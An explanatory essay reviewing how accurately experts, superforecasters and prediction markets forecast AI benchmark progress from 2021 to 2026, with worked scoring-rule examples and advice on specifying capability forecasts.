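In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reported that the score had reached 50.3% by the first deadline, three years early. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57% by that date, and the best system scored about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

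The MATH error was large partly because of when the deadline fell. The 50.3% result came out that day, and the previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. The forecasters also did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition test and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool a classifier.

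Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made some errors look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would pass 50.3% by 2026.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than him, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Two results are a small sample, but they show that good forecasts were possible a year after the surprise of 2022.

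### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

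| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The domain experts did better on all four, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, including the cost of green hydrogen, so they did not underrate all new technology. The median forecast of the whole group was more accurate than most individuals, but neither the median nor the individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

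Two AI safety researchers had publicly forecast AI's results at the olympiad earlier that year. The Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* quotes Paul Christiano's estimate of 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's of more than 16%. Christiano gave 4% to the harder feat of solving the contest's hardest problem. In 2025 the models won gold without solving that problem.

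### How bad was 2.3%?

Forecasters commonly use two scoring rules. If someone gives a probability p to an event that then happens,

Brier score = (1 − p)²

logarithmic score = −ln p

Lower is better on both. If the event does not happen, 1 − p takes the place of p. (This Brier score is half of what the version for multiple-choice exams would give on a yes-or-no question.)

| Forecast of olympiad gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier score had there been no gold | Logarithmic score had there been no gold |
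|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

For comparison, *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the Metaculus community on the AI questions from a 2018–19 tournament that had been resolved by then. Both groups therefore did very badly on the olympiad. The logarithmic rule separates the two groups more clearly because the gap between their scores depends on the ratio of their probabilities. A forecast of 0.1% would also score much worse under the logarithmic rule (6.91), but its Brier score would hardly change (0.998).

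But a single event is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Events with a 2.3% probability happen about once in 43 tries, and one olympiad can't show whether this was such a case or a bad forecast. The result was 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters' (8.6 / 2.3), so an observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would end up 79% confident in the experts'. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the questions were not independent. Better language models raised all four results, so the superforecasters may have made one mistake that affected all four forecasts.

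Even a whole tournament may not show which of two good teams is better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals scored 0.26 points higher per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

### A good year for forecasters

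Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
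| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, and the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Judging by the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, some had not extended the existing trend on Cybench. Others misjudged companies' incentives rather than AI, expecting companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at such contests might also look good at cyberattacks.

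People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than the other forecasters, but they were no more accurate overall. The whole group was less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year. She gave five about an 80% chance each and the other five, which were harder, about 20%. She reviewed these forecasts on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

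AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, and several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. AI could probably also make a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. Among the harder tasks, one was to write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. She thought AI had met this one in spirit, although people doubted that the models could explain their results well enough. She didn't know whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, but she was sure that none could organise a wedding for 100 guests.

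Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone doesn't show this, because her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if spread evenly, and there were two clear successes and two arguable ones. Her conclusion depends more on how far mathematics was ahead of her predictions. She also warned that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

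### Why Todd's forecasts were too low

In October, Todd (2026) published the most wide-ranging review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

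The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. In August 2025 he had also forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but the best score was 94% by September.

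He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, although going from 2% to 4% may be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to extend the odds of a correct answer instead of the score:

odds = score / (100% − score)

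FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% at the end of September 2026. Adding the same number of points per month after 2025 as before gives about 70% for September. The odds, meaning the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, rose from 0.020 to 0.69 by the end of 2025, roughly 34-fold in a year. Continuing at that rate gives about 91%, much closer to the actual score.

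But the forecast depends on where the trend starts. Starting from the 24% that o3 reached in December 2024 gives only about 55%. Extending a trend is a good default, but a forecaster still has to choose the scale and the starting point, and it is easy to see afterwards which choice would have worked.

### Forecasts that were too high

The survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, was further off on the same benchmark. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Forecasters in the survey had reasoned that companies were training models specifically for this benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the scores down, but OpenAI later found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct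 solutions, which makes that explanation more plausible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 and developers to concentrate on letting models run longer before they answered. He had also expected new chip factories to open much faster than they did. He now thinks he was probably wrong to expect AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps.

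Elon Musk's forecasts have a worse record, and Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic does not fit them well. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. In August 2026, Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with a later date.

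Gary Marcus also scored his own forecasts, and counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He says, for example, that general intelligence did not arrive, that AI agents did not become reliable and that GPT-5 was underwhelming. He was right about general intelligence, but even the fast-progress forecasters in the AI Digest survey mostly expected human-level machines later than 2025. Whether GPT-5 was underwhelming is a matter of opinion, and Marcus judged it himself. Because "high confidence" is not a number, nobody can compute a Brier score from it. His record is evidence against the boldest company claims, but it can't be compared with the tournament results.

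### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has also made a bet that other people will judge. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even on average, although both men pledged to donate regardless of who wins.

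The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Marcus and Brundage say four of the tasks reach the limits of what the most proficient people can do. These appear to be writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and translating any published proof into checkable form. AI would have to do at least two of these four to complete eight tasks.

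The bet is still open. In the opinion of Marcus, one of the two parties, "approximately zero" of the tasks had been solved as of 2 September 2026. The next day, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games. Those results are relevant to the video-game task, and AI's formally checked proofs of open problems are relevant to the proof-translation task. Neither achievement meets the terms as written; the proof task, for example, requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. An undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

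### When a score arrives, and what follows

Forecasters can be wrong about when AI will reach a score or about what reaching it will imply, and a single probability may not show which mistake they are making. Suppose two people each give an 18% chance that AI will be doing most mathematical research by a certain date, and both think this requires a near-perfect score on some benchmark. One thinks AI has a 20% chance of reaching the score and, if it does, a 90% chance of going on to do most of the research. The other puts these chances at 90% and 20%. If AI then reaches the score early, the first person should raise the forecast from 18% to about 90%, while the second should raise it only to about 20%.

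Todd made both errors about mathematics. He underestimated how fast FrontierMath scores would rise, and he overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Better data on FrontierMath would have corrected only the first.

The two errors can also be in opposite directions. *AI 2027* overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it forecast the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated the scores and underestimated revenue. Someone who had known the SWE-bench score in advance might have lowered their revenue forecast, making it less accurate.

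People can also expect too much to follow from an ability. Douglas Hofstadter did this with chess, and Kokotajlo may have done it with propaganda. Todd and most other forecasters avoided this mistake about the wider economy. They expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there have been none.

Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect rapid progress on them and still expect human-level machines to take decades. Settling a disagreement with such a person would take evidence of how well scores predict useful work, rather than another benchmark record. The survey's weaker results on real-world questions suggest that forecasters have had less of that evidence.

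### Why "AI cannot" is a weak forecast

A claim that AI cannot do something is also a forecast, usually without a date. Many such claims have been based on the failures of systems at the time. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar reaction to ARC, where four years of very low scores convinced many people that real progress would take years. Within months, o3 scored much higher than earlier models on both ARC and FrontierMath.

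A model's failure on a kind of problem today is weak evidence about whether AI will solve it later. Someone who thinks AI never will and someone who thinks it will within two years both expect today's model to fail, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1. A score near zero also doesn't show whether the model is missing one technique or ten. On the MATH benchmark, a single new system raised the record from about 7% to about 50%.

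A claim about an AI system's limits carries more weight when it explains what causes them and what would remove them. The theoretical limit on transformers that answer without writing out steps is one example. It still holds, and experiments found that written steps help where the theory suggests they should. Chollet's explanation for language models' early failures on ARC was similar, because it allowed that a system able to combine stored programs into new ones could do better.

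A forecast can be wrong even when it comes with a stated mechanism. Bender and Koller predicted that a model trained only on text would not complete "three plus five equals", and they explained why. GPT-3's success therefore counted against part of their explanation. When a critic only lists tasks that models fail, a success removes one task from the list, and the critic can add another.

Thinking about mechanisms also helps people forecast what AI will become able to do. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 he asked what developers could do next with a model that predicted text. They could make it generate text as a chatbot, then let it write "notes to self" on the way to an answer, then have several copies check each other's work. He got much of the sequence right and thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

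### How to write a capability forecast

The wording of a forecasting question can change the result more than a year of progress does. Soon after Steinhardt's June 2023 deadline, GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3% on MATH, about 15 points above the official result. Readers of his post disagreed about whether such a score should count in similar forecasts. One objected that a program can try 1,000 possible answers to a contest problem, so the test would no longer measure problem-solving.

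A forecaster can settle most such disputes beforehand by writing down seven things:

1. **The sense of reasoning.** The claim may concern right answers, a general procedure or a human-like process. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are already generally intelligent against several definitions of the term, and only the one based on performance supported it.
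2. **The test.** This includes the version, whether the problems are private, and the score that counts as success.
3. **The harness and budget.** The terms should cover tools, memory, attempts and money. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.
4. **The shortcut controls.** The forecaster should estimate how well a system without the ability could do. Cotra chose the game *Slay the Spire 2* partly because a model had probably memorised less about it than about the original.
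5. **The human baseline.** It matters who the people were, how much they practised, what tools they had and whether anyone rewarded them for the thing being measured.
6. **The date.** It should cover the system as well as the result. Traders on the olympiad question argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving an old contest's problems, until Christiano ruled that only a system built before the 2025 contest would count.
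7. **The conclusion that each outcome would license.** Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* did this before the 2025 olympiad, separating results that might create hype from results that would reveal something new.

The forecaster then adds a probability and names a judge. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* has rules worth copying. They let systems use scratch space, barred training on the test set, accepted results only from papers or companies' official announcements, and made Steinhardt the judge of unclear cases.

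Short deadlines let forecasters learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Forecasters who do well in them won't necessarily be right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks.

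### A worked example: learning an unfamiliar game

Consider the claim that AI cannot learn an unfamiliar environment as efficiently as people. Someone could have turned it into a forecast in March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 came out:

| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sense of reasoning | A general procedure for exploring new games and planning in them, whether or not it resembles the human one |
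| Test | At least 90% on ARC-AGI-3's private games |
| Harness and budget | No help specific to any game; ARC Prize's limit on moves; **memory between moves still to be decided** |
| Shortcut controls | Private games with new mechanics, and a statement from the developer about any training on similar games |
| Human baseline | The median number of moves among people who completed each level |
| Date | 31 December 2026 |

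Whether GPT-6 Astra met the forecast depends on the unfinished entry. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carried forward only its visible notes, and 99.9% with the adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning. The forecast resolved as "yes" if it allowed the adapter. If it required the standard harness, Astra's score was too low, and the question stays open until another model passes or the year ends.

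The choice of memory rule affects the forecaster's score as much as it affects the claim. Someone who gave a 20% chance of success would get a poor Brier score of 0.64 with the adapter, but an excellent 0.04 in the standard harness if no model passes by the deadline. The logarithmic scores would be 1.61 and 0.22.

Writing two questions, one for each harness, avoids the problem. The forecaster can then say in advance what each combination would mean:

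| Result by the deadline | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A model passes in both harnesses | The claim is false for these games, even when the model must keep its own notes |
| A model passes only with the adapter | The claim is false for these games if software preserves the model's reasoning; keeping adequate notes is still a weakness |
| No model passes in either | The claim holds for 2026 models on this test, which is not evidence that AI can never do it |

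Astra's September scores fit the second row. That conclusion does not require anyone to decide which harness is the "real" test.

"As efficiently" also needs a unit. ARC Prize counts moves, while Cotra prefers to compare computation. She estimates that a ten-year-old's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ per token. On those rough figures, a child who plays for 50 hours uses as much computation as a model does in processing 450 million tokens:

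(50 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵) / (4 × 10¹¹) = 4.5 × 10⁸

This leaves out what the child and the model learned beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would count. To include it, a forecaster would need to know what was in the model's training data, which companies seldom publish.
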